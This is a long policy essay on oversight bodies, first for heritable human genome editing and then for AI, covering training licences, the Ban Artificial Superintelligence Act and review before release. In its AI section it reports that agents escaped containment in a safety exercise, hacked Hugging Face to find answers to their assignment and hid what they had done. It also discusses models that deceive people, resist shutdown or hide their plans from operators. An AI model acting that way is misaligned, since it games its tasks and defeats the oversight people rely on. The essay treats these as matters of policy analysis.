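Canada's fertility agency lacked the powers it needed to regulate existing clinics. A national body for heritable genome editing could avoid this problem by settling its powers before anyone applies to it. The time it has to do so depends on how quickly the science advances and on whether anyone attempts heritable editing before the science is ready.

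### How close is the technology?

In 2018, while working at a university in Shenzhen, He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. Most strains of HIV need the protein this gene makes to enter cells, so he hoped the children would be resistant. One couple had twin girls that year, and another had a child in 2019. The children had little to gain, because clinics can already wash an HIV-positive man's sperm so that he does not infect his partner or child, and because his own data suggested that his edits did not match the natural variant known to protect people. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

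Chinese investigators found that He had forged his ethics approval. A national licence that any embryologist can look up is much harder to forge than a hospital form. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans beforehand. In 2020, the National Academies commission called for an international channel through which people who learn of such plans could report them, though it knew of no real precedent for one.

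He Jiankui used the original CRISPR method. The teams at Columbia and Cambridge that reported editing human embryos in June 2026 used base editing. Doctors had already cured a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder in 2025 with a customised set of base-editing molecules, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Those edits were somatic, and an embryo is a harder case because an error in its first cell can end up anywhere in the body.

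The number of errors a base editor makes depends heavily on its guide, the short strand of RNA that steers it to the target, so a good result with one gene is weak evidence about another. Jerabek and colleagues at Columbia tried one guide for PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and another for a pair of haemoglobin genes. With the PCSK9 guide, they found unintended editing at only one of 121 suspect sites picked by one method elsewhere in the genome, and in fewer than 1% of the DNA readings there. The haemoglobin guide led to edits at 11 of the 14 suspect sites they checked. At the worst of these, about 37% of readings had changed, not much below the rate at the intended target.

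The Cambridge team checked ten suspected off-target sites and found editing rates of 0.15% or less. But in 10 of the 12 embryos that developed furthest, the editor also changed a DNA letter close to its target, as Bower and colleagues report. The extra change makes no difference to the protein in NANOG, the gene they were disabling, but it might in another gene.

Most of the embryos that the Columbia team examined cell by cell were mosaic, probably because the scientists made most of their injections after the fertilised egg had copied its DNA. By then there were four copies of the gene to change instead of two, and the editor often missed some. Jerabek and colleagues think they would have to edit before the copying begins, roughly 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation. They had too little data on earlier injections to say whether this works.

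Stepan Jerabek, the study's first author, doubts that the remaining problems will be easy to fix, including the large deletions the team first reported in September. "In order to edit a gene, you first have to damage DNA," he said in Columbia University's announcement.

By late 2025 at least two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had said they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised nearly $30 million and said it would first find out whether the method could be made safe. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worried that the June preprint might inspire wealthy people to try base editing on embryos (王, 2026, *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*). The biochemist Alexis Komor said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

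The scientists who did the experiments would like others to decide what happens next. Dieter Egli, who led the Columbia work, told Zimmer (2026) of the *New York Times* that a scientist can supply data for the discussion but should then let others take over. The Cambridge researchers want ethical inquiry, oversight and broad public support before anyone uses embryo editing in a clinic, according to Nature Asia (2026). The most detailed American plan for who might make these decisions is five years old.

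### The Walters proposal

LeRoy Walters, Robert Cook-Deegan and Eli Adashi set out the plan in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. They admire the NIH committee's work on gene therapy but consider it a historical anomaly that an adviser to a funding agency ended up overseeing a branch of medicine. Their plan divides the work among three bodies.

The first, a Technical Advisory Committee, would advise the FDA. It would meet in public three times a year and review the evidence on somatic and heritable editing. It would ask whether an editor hits the intended site and only that site, how often it succeeds, what else it changes, and whether the change would have the expected effect on health. The FDA could invite researchers to describe their failures as well as their successes.

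Including somatic editing is the cleverest part of the design, although the paper does not present it that way. Somatic treatments are already in clinics, so the committee would have clinical evidence to review from its first meeting onward. That would make it more like the British fertility regulator than the xenotransplantation authority.

The second body, a Bioethics Advisory Commission, would deal only with heritable editing. Congress would authorise and fund it as a separate agency, and the President would appoint its members. It would consult the people most affected, as well as religious and civic organisations, and could sponsor surveys to measure public agreement. Its hardest task would be to write criteria for when there is enough agreement to allow a first clinical use.

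The commission would report to the health secretary and publish its findings in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The public would then have 60 days to comment. The secretary would have a legal duty to respond to the commission and to the comments within 180 days of publication, and would pass the advice on to the head of the FDA.

The third part is a global forum every three to five years, perhaps run by the World Health Organization (WHO). It would summarise the science and keep an inventory of how different countries regulate editing, but have no power over them. The international summits of 2015 and 2018 are the model. In 2026, a central finding about base editing changed in three months, too fast for a forum that meets so rarely. The technical committee could have kept up, since it would probably have met at least once in between.

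### One application, step by step

A man and a woman might both have beta-thalassaemia, the blood disease that Martin Cline's patients had, because each has the same single-letter mistake in both copies of a haemoglobin gene. Every embryo they make would inherit the disease, so they could not use embryo testing to choose a healthy one. A base editor could in principle change the wrong letter back to the normal one. This is about as strong as an application could be, because the disease is serious, the couple has no other way to have a healthy child related to both of them, and the edit would only restore a version of the gene that most people already have.

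Their clinic, say in Boston, applies to the FDA, which reviews the file in confidence while the technical committee discusses the method in public. On the evidence available in 2026, the committee would have to advise against using it. The clean record of the PCSK9 guide does not help this couple, because their clinic needs a guide for a different gene. The committee would want the new guide tested in embryos that carry the thalassaemia mutation. Other couples would have to donate the embryos, and the clinic would have to find private money, because Congress does not let NIH fund research that destroys embryos. If the results do not satisfy the committee, the clinic may wait four months for the next meeting.

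Suppose that after some years the clinic can edit embryos uniformly and without detectable damage. The commission must then determine whether the country accepts the use. It hears from people with thalassaemia, some of whom want the treatment for their own families, while others resent the suggestion that people like them should not be born. It also looks at surveys. If 60% of adults approve and 25% object strongly, the commission has to decide whether that is a consensus, using criteria that it wrote itself, preferably before it knew the survey results.

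If the commission finds in favour and publishes on 1 March, comments close on 30 April. The secretary must respond by 28 August, but the response may be a one-page refusal. Even so, this would be an improvement on the 1970s, when the health secretary never adopted the IVF ethics board's advice.

Walters and colleagues are unclear about who makes the final decision. In one passage, they give the health secretary final authority to approve or disapprove each protocol. In another, they require approval from the country's bioethics advisory group as well as a technical review. If the commission rejected the Boston couple's application but the secretary wanted to approve it, the couple could proceed under the first rule but not the second.

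The first reading fits the rest of the plan better. The plan describes the commission as advisory and details only its power to demand a response. But anyone who fears that a President will appoint a health secretary enthusiastic about heritable editing should prefer the second. Congress could also divide the decisions. The commission would decide whether a class of use is acceptable, such as editing for couples whose children would all inherit a serious disease, and could block the whole class. The FDA would decide whether a particular clinic is ready. That would spare individual families a national debate about their case and keep the secretary out of individual cases.

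If the Boston clinic gets its approval and the woman has a child, somebody has to follow that child's health, but the plan doesn't assign anyone to do it. The FDA already asks companies to follow patients for up to 15 years after some kinds of gene therapy. For a child edited as an embryo, 15 years of follow-up would probably end years before the child passed the edit on.

### The academies and the WHO

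The National Academies' 2020 report covers some of what the American plan leaves out. It recommends that any country considering heritable editing have "competent regulatory bodies" that can meet a list of conditions, though it does not call for every country to create a new body. It also proposes several international bodies.

| Task | Walters and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the science | A committee advising the FDA, three public meetings a year | An international panel, meeting about once a year or more, that advises national regulators |
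| Judging public acceptance | A commission appointed by the President | Each country for itself, plus an international body before any new class of use |
| Deciding on an application | The health secretary, possibly with the commission's approval | A national body, case by case |
| Following the children | Nobody named | Long-term monitoring, with published outcomes |
| Receiving reports of rogue work | Nobody named | An international channel that alerts national authorities |

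The reporting channel would have been the most useful of these in 2018. The commission compares it to the World Anti-Doping Agency's system, which lets anyone report a suspected violation. Informants could stay anonymous, and nobody would publish the details of a complaint without an investigation, because a false accusation can ruin a clinic. National regulators would investigate, so a country without one would have nobody to handle reports.

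The commission expected the first uses to involve about 10 to 20 cases, after which it wanted a worldwide pause to review the results. The pause is sensible, but even with 20 children, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a problem affecting one in ten would appear in none of them, and many problems would not appear for decades.

Another condition would be hard for the United States to meet because heritable editing would take place in fertility clinics, which the FDA does not license. The National Academies therefore suggest that the government would have to consider whether the FDA or other regulators need more authority over reproductive medicine. The American plan creates new advisers for the FDA but doesn't provide for clinic inspectors. Britain would have less to do, since Parliament could amend its embryo law as it did for mitochondrial donation.

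A regulator also has to choose how to define the diseases that qualify, and embryo testing offers two models. Britain keeps a list of approved conditions, so patients can check whether theirs qualifies. In France, a review committee at each major centre decides case by case whether a couple's disease is "particularly serious and not curable", and reports its decisions to the national biomedical agency every year. The French system suits a new technique better, because a disease can be mild in one family and fatal in another. The annual reports also let the agency see what standard the committees have been applying.

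The WHO took a broader and looser approach. It appointed an expert committee in December 2018, a few weeks after He's announcement, and the 18 members worked for two years. Safety and efficacy were outside their remit, so their report complements the academies'. WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) offers a framework that a hospital, a country or an international organisation could adapt. It covers 13 kinds of tool, including treaties, licensing, conditions on research funding, patents, scientific journals' rules and clinician training. It then works through hypothetical scenarios, including one in which unscrupulous entrepreneurs and clinics expand assisted reproduction into heritable editing.

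For a country that cannot afford a specialised regulator, relying on patent holders, journals and funders is more practical than the academies' list. A patent holder can refuse to license an editing tool for use in embryos, and a journal can refuse to publish the results, without any new law. But each of these controls belongs to a different organisation. A journal can only refuse a paper after the children are born, and a funder has no power over a company with its own investors. He Jiankui got past several of these safeguards, and nobody was responsible for noticing that they had all failed at once.

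The WHO also began a global registry of genome editing trials in 2019, which would cover any heritable editing trials. But it lists only the trials that people choose to register, and He Jiankui's experiment suggests that the ones regulators most need to know about will be missing.

### Rules without a body

The United States, Japan and South Africa have all dealt with heritable editing without creating a body of this kind, and each shows a different problem.

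The American ban is a clause in the FDA's annual budget. Normally a clinical trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. The clause stops the FDA from acknowledging applications for heritable changes, so the 30 days never start and no clinic can lawfully go ahead. As a result, the agency also never learns from applications who wants to make such changes, with which tool and for which disease.

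The clause does not prevent laboratory research, and the Columbia experiments show that the remaining oversight is local. The university's own ethics committee supervised the work, the most important American embryo-editing research so far. The money came first from the technology transfer office of a chemistry institute in Prague, where Jerabek also works, and later from a related foundation, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). None of this was improper, and the scientists were open about the risks they found. But when the main safety finding changed, no public committee was responsible for asking why.

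Because the ban is part of a spending bill, it also lapses unless Congress renews it every year. If Congress left it out once, deliberately or by mistake, the ordinary 30-day rule would return. The FDA could still halt a trial, but it would have a month to make its first decision on a kind of medicine it had been forbidden to consider since 2016.

Until Japan legislated in July 2026, it relied on guidelines that told researchers not to transfer edited embryos to a womb but carried no criminal penalties and left doubts about private fertility clinics. A statute is much better suited to stopping someone like He Jiankui. It also stays in force until parliament changes it, so Japan does not risk an accidental lapse, as the United States does. But Japan lacks a dedicated body to follow the science, and legal definitions in this field tend to become outdated. Britain's embryo law, for example,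 failed to anticipate cloning. In Japan, officials in existing ministries will have to spot such gaps alongside their other duties.

In 2024 South Africa added a section on heritable editing to its national guidelines on health research ethics, with conditions such as scientific justification and long-term monitoring. Critics read this as permission. The country's health law already restricted the manipulation of embryos' genetic material, but in a sentence about cloning, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered editing. A scientist could therefore have concluded that the guidelines allowed heritable editing and the law prohibited it. The authorities later withdrew the guidance, and in October 2026 the country held a dialogue on the subject.

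The dialogue should have come first. The National Academies put clear direction about what is legal first on their list of issues for national systems, and they also want each country to consult its public before any clinical use. A standing commission might have caught the conflict between the guideline and the statute before publication, but it might also have written the same guideline and defended it more strongly.

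### Does a body that can approve presume approval?

Supporters of a lasting ban object that a government which builds a route to approval has already half decided to approve. Once there are forms, criteria and salaried reviewers, they argue, public debate moves from whether to allow clinical use to when. The wording of the American plan supports their argument. Its commission is supposed to determine when social consensus "is sufficient to warrant the initiation" of clinical use, but not when opposition is sufficient to end consideration of it. The academies' report uses the more careful phrase "when, if ever", but most of its recommendations still describe a pathway towards the clinic.

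Distrust of committees is only part of the case for a ban. Somatic editing treats a sick person who can weigh the risks. Heritable editing instead offers prospective parents a way to have a genetically related child without their disease, and the risk falls on that child and all later descendants, none of whom exist yet. Most couples who fear passing on a single-gene disease can use embryo testing instead. Egli himself says that gene editing "is not the method of choice" when a technology without its risks is available.

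A ban on transferring edited embryos is also clear, while "serious disease" is much easier to reinterpret broadly. Britain's list of conditions for embryo testing now includes choosing an embryo because its tissue matches a sick brother or sister, which may be a good use but has little to do with the embryo's own health. Editing PCSK9 raises a similar concern. Jerabek and colleagues chose it because scientists understand it well, but their edit disables a working gene, which tends to lower cholesterol, and they point out that it would not qualify under the academies' rules. They also cite a study proposing that parents might one day edit many genes at once to prevent common illnesses such as heart disease. A body that allowed this could easily go on to allow editing for ordinary parents who want healthier than average children.

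Those who favour regulated use can respond by pointing to the thalassaemia couple. Under a ban, however safe editing becomes, the couple can only have a sick child, use a donor's eggs or sperm, adopt, or have no children. That is a lot to ask of them to prevent others from misusing a technique. Embryo testing also fails many couples who can use it, because they may end up with too few healthy embryos to achieve a birth. Editing the affected embryos could give them more chances. Few people would benefit at first, perhaps very few, but a rare disease is no less of a burden to the people who have it.

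The history of earlier bodies gives both sides some support. The British fertility authority kept approving mitochondrial donation after Parliament had voted for it, while the NIH committee began by refusing heritable changes and never lifted that refusal. A body's starting position probably matters more than its power to approve.

The usual reply to the objection is that a ban without a body leaves nobody monitoring the field. This is currently true of the United States, but monitoring does not require the power to approve. A government can give one office the duty to follow the science, receive reports of rogue clinics and publish what it learns, while the ban stays in force and only the legislature can lift it. The technical committee in the American plan is already close to this, since it reviews evidence but does not authorise anything.

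Opponents of heritable editing may still object to a monitoring office because it will probably announce one day that the technique is safe, which would create pressure to allow it. But companies will make the same announcement with or without an office, and probably sooner, and a ban that depends on nobody knowing whether editing works would not last long anyway. A public committee could also question such claims; in June 2026, for example, it could have asked the Columbia team how thoroughly they had looked for large deletions.

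Supporters of regulated use would lose more under this arrangement. The thalassaemia couple would have to wait for Congress to act even after the technical committee was satisfied, and Congress has kept its present ban for a decade. Extending the response duty to legislators could help. For example, if the committee found that a use had become safe enough, the duty could require Congress to vote within a fixed time, with the ban continuing if the vote failed. This would assure opponents that no official could lift the ban without a vote, while guaranteeing patients a response from Congress.

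All of this can begin before a decision about the commission. Congress could leave the budget clause unchanged and still pay for a technical committee that meets three times a year. The committee could start with the somatic treatments doctors already use.

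## What would a licence to train a frontier AI model require?

A technical committee on genome editing could examine edited embryos before deciding whether a clinic should use the method. An official licensing an AI training run would have no model to test yet, so they would have to judge the company's plans, earlier models and precautions. American law does not require such a licence, but a bill now before Congress would.

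### From notice to permission

Belfield expects licensing to grow out of a simple duty to notify, with requirements tightening as models become more capable. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is the usual measure of a run's size. The run would be about 25 times as large as GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

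The company starts by notifying the government. This is a small step, but until recently governments heard about a leading model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them in advance.

The company then forecasts what the model will be able to do. Developers usually train several small models, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the planned model. This method predicts a model's average error fairly well but is much worse at predicting a particular ability, such as breaking into a bank's network. The forecast is therefore the weakest part of the application, and the other parts have to allow for it being wrong.

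The main document is a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already have to write safety cases. The company might argue that its model probably won't be able to design a dangerous virus, that only a few vetted employees could use the model during training if it did have this ability, and that the company will test for the ability at fixed points and stop training if it appears. Belfield proposes having independent assessors comment on the case, or having outside auditors carry out the whole assessment.

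The company must also show that nobody can steal the model. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security against such theft. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state requires the highest levels, and he thinks companies would need help from intelligence agencies to reach them. Security needs to be in place before training starts, as well as after it ends, because someone who steals a half-trained model avoids every later check.

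The regulator then approves the run, asks for changes or refuses. Belfield proposes that the run should go ahead only if the regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough, but he doesn't say how low that is. He expects the extra burden to be small, since companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. He is probably right about the paperwork, but waiting could cost far more. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, and a two-month review would cost almost $290 million. A company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but it would still press hard for a quick answer.

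Once the run begins, the regulator needs to know that the company is training only what it declared. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were working on one, an auditor who challenged 50 chips would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing them all. But a late answer shows only that a chip is busy, and nearly every chip is busy in a data centre that also serves millions of customers. The auditor would therefore have to compare the results with detailed usage reports and sometimes send inspectors. Independent testers could also examine unfinished versions of the model during the run.

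Belfield would enforce all this by allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This could work better than a fine, because some steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, he counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare AI licensing with American regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. In each of those industries, a company has to show that its product is safe before selling or operating it. The comparisons are mainly useful for working out how much a developer could show about a model's safety before training it.

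The system for approving aircraft would suit a finished AI model much better than a planned one. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, including all its parts, and separately approves the factory that will make copies. Before passengers board, engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and test pilots can fly a prototype. An untrained model also has a design, made up of code, a collection of data and a planned size, but nobody can predict the model's behaviour from these the way an engineer can calculate the load on a wing. Its abilities also do not come in separate parts that could be tested individually. Approving copies would be easier than in aviation, since every copy of a model's weights is identical.

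Mark and Scher see the FDA as an example of how a regulator can stay involved throughout development. A drug company tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and the FDA reviews the evidence before the company can sell it. But the compound already exists when the FDA first considers it. Training a model is more like making the compound, which a company can generally do without the FDA's permission. The nearest thing to an animal test would be an experiment on a smaller model. Animal tests use the same drug that patients will receive, but a smaller model may lack the ability that worries the regulator.

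Nuclear power has the most suitable licensing sequence, because a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The science is less comparable, because engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate how a core will behave before anyone builds it. A reactor under construction is also harmless until it has fuel, whereas a half-trained model already works and its developers can use it. Mark and Scher want AI developers to adopt accident prevention features like those of reactors, including air-gapping (keeping the computers off outside networks) and measures to stop the weights from getting out.

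A regulator can test those features before the run begins. It can try to break into the data centre, check who has access, and confirm that the stopping rules name someone with the authority to stop the run. The licence would then approve the company and its facilities rather than the model. Permission to run a high-containment laboratory is similar, in that inspectors check the airlocks because nobody yet knows what a new virus will do. The licence could also forbid the company's own staff from using the model before further tests. That would cover internal use, which otherwise falls between a training licence and a release review.

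### Free speech and the need for a new law

American companies would probably challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, because courts there have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program was speech, and an appeal court distinguished the code that people read from the version that only machines read.

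Mark and Scher infer from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, a limit on the size of training runs should be fairly easy to defend, since it leaves everyone free to publish algorithms. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that AI has strong protection.

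On that assumption, a licence would be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts tolerate licensing of speech if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. These safeguards are unnecessary if the rule regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content.

The requirement that the government justify a refusal conflicts with Belfield's plan, in which a training run cannot proceed until the regulator is satisfied. The difference could decide many applications. If nobody can forecast whether a model will be able to design a virus, Belfield's regulator would refuse the licence, but a regulator that has to prove its case in court may have to grant it. A statute could reduce the conflict by basing refusals on things the regulator can prove, such as inadequate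 security.

A ban would be harder to defend because, if the First Amendment covers AI development, it might have to meet the test for censorship, which requires that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. Mark and Scher think courts would want hard evidence, and as of 2025 had seen no demonstration of AI causing destruction.

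The government would now have more evidence to show a court. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI models working on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they had done. This is good evidence that containment can fail, though the danger it shows is far smaller than that of a hydrogen bomb.

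Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, whatever the courts decide about speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. No existing agency has clear authority over general AI capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the Biden administration asked to develop AI standards, can only set voluntary ones.

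A new agency would also have to write its rules, which is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complicated rule, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These stages could take seven months to a year, not counting the time needed to draft the rule, answer the comments or set up the agency. Congress can shorten the process, and Mark and Scher advise it to exempt an AI agency from White House review because the rules would otherwise arrive too late for the newest models.

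### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It is the clearest AI counterpart to an oversight body for heritable genome editing, because it would create a government department to prevent something its sponsors believe nobody has built yet. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

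According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill prohibits building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced a broader ban three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later definition drops "match", which excludes systems that are only as good as a person, and replaces "a broad range" with "most", which is harder to meet.

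The bill sets separate rules for "advanced AI", which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Work on these systems would have to pause at once until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

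The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles, with scientific advice from an independent board. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist being shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards an international ban. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), companies would have to give the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems.

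The penalties could include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins reports that employees could also face ten-year bans from the industry. The September summary included the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

In the earlier model of when to build an oversight body, the public went unprotected during the years it took to set one up. Under this bill, developers would instead pause work during that time, which removes the main drawback of starting late and gives them a strong reason to want the department running soon.

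But the pause has no fixed end, and "fully staffed" is a strange condition for a government department, since most have vacancies. Canada's fertility agency waited years for regulations that never came. If the same happened here, a temporary pause would become an indefinite ban. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly filling the posts and approving weak rules. The bill would reduce both risks if it listed the rules and posts required before the pause can end, and required Congress to vote if they were not in place by a certain date.

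### Which models would the law cover?

Any licensing requirement for training needs a measurable condition that determines when it applies. The bill uses computing power for the pause and capability-based definitions for the permanent ban.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What it would cover in late 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | Before training | Models at least half as large as GPT-4, by computation | Capable models that took less computation |
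| 10²⁶ operations | Before training | Models that took at least five times as much as GPT-4 | The same, and more of them |
| A dangerous ability found in tests | During or after training | Any model with that ability, whatever its size | Abilities that nobody tested for or that a model concealed |
| Better than a typical adult in most cognitive domains | During or after training | Arguably the leading models | Dangerous models with narrow abilities |
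| Better than leading specialists in most cognitive domains | During or after training | Probably no public model, though some qualify in particular fields | Most models that could do serious harm |

Computing power is the only one of these that a company and a regulator can both calculate in advance. Belfield accepts that it is only a proxy for what governments care about.

A well-funded start-up can afford to train a model that reaches the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A typical AI chip of GPT-4's time can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. A threshold of 10²⁶ would raise the cost to about $140 million. Belfield's argument that licensing would affect only a few very rich companies is much more convincing at the higher threshold.

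Even the lower threshold would miss some strong models. At the same prices, DeepSeek's $6 million training run would have used at most about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the bill's limit. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or a way to spread training over many small sites, would weaken his whole plan.

Better algorithms also make it hard to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield wants it to rise over time so that it still covers only the few largest models. That makes sense if the danger comes from the newest models. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because developers can reach that ability with less computation each year.

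Somebody will therefore have to revise the threshold. Wilkins says the bill would let the head of the new department adjust it as the technology advances. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set the threshold at 10²⁶ and let the energy secretary propose a new definition. Congress would have to approve the change, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. Letting the department decide is faster, and should survive in court if Congress grants the power explicitly. Requiring a vote leaves more control with elected legislators, but they might take longer to approve a new threshold than companies take to train the next model.

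A licence requirement triggered by measured capability avoids most of these problems, because it covers dangerous models even if they are small and exempts harmless ones even if they are large. But a regulator cannot use it to make a company apply before training, because there is no model to measure yet. The best the regulator can do is test the company's previous model and estimate how much more capable the new one is likely to be. Tests during training would then help, provided that someone has agreed beforehand which results would stop the run.

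The bill includes a list of this kind. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify their own functions. The Hugging Face incident suggests that existing models can deceive people, so the ban, read literally, might apply to much of the present industry.

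The bill can also be read more mildly. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign that the bill's official summary says to watch for. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if every system that had one were illegal. Congress should settle this in the text, because it determines whether the department would close down products or order repairs.

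### Does superintelligence already exist?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Axios notes that Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill, so he would find it hard to deny that some models already have at least one of the listed traits.

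The objection is weaker against the definition of superintelligence itself, though how much weaker depends on what "human" means. The best models of late 2026 are better than a typical adult at mathematics, programming and most written examinations. A prosecutor could make a serious case that they qualify if the bill means a typical adult, but they probably do not if it means the best specialist in each field, even though they are ahead in some fields. The result also depends on how one counts domains, including whether chemistry and medieval history should count equally and whether running a company for a year is a cognitive task. The leading models would almost certainly have qualified under the sponsors' original wording, which included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks.

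The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear. There is no good evidence that existing models could do this, but nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators would have to test for smaller abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or hide its plans from its operators, and then judge whether these together would let it disempower humanity. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes a simpler definition from Casar, who describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that it is beyond human ability to control or turn off. Under this definition, a highly capable system would be legal if people could still control it and turn it off. However, a company might not learn that it had broken the law until it tried to turn a system off and failed.

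Supporters think the argument over definitions is a reason to act sooner. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws often use categories only experts can interpret. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. It also mentions that OpenAI's president had just declared that the world was in the era of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals people at most intellectual work.

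Yampolskiy's reply defends the department well. Britain's fertility regulator decides case by case what counts as a serious disease, and an AI department could similarly decide which test results call for new precautions. But the reply does much less to justify a prison sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Unlike a doctor who knowingly transfers an edited embryo to a womb, an engineer may start an approved training run without knowing that it will produce a banned system.

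Some experts who want AI regulation also oppose the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and might accept a pause of several years, but objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. Others worry that China would carry on while American companies stopped.

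Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders answers by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The comparison works better for the pause than for the ban. Inspectors could count missiles and could probably count large data centres, but they would struggle to agree on whether a foreign model was better than people at most things. Until there is a treaty, the objection to acting unilaterally remains serious.

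The bill has support from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Casar argues that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good argument for a licence, but a licence does not need to depend on a definition of superintelligence.

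In September, Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in the Republican Congress. Democrats did well in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants a pause and a ban to be the party's first priority. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January, which gives them a chance to redraft it. They could limit the criminal penalties to acts that a company can recognise in advance, such as starting a large training run without a charter, hiding one from inspectors, or continuing after the department has ordered it to stop. Nobody would then go to prison for wrongly forecasting a model's abilities, and the department could decide which abilities are too dangerous as it learned to measure them.

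## What does review before release do now?

Officials who review a model before release can test it, unlike those who license its training. By December 2026 the US government was reviewing some of the most capable American models before release, although no law required companies to take part. It had set up the reviews in a few months, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

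### What testers can find out

Testers can give a finished model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and see whether it succeeds. They can also check how well its safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of those the model doesn't refuse, but nobody can tell how easily people will get round these precautions until there is a model to test. The results affect what kind of release is acceptable. A model that could write a destructive computer worm might be safe enough to offer through a service that blocks such requests. Publishing its weights would be riskier, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards.

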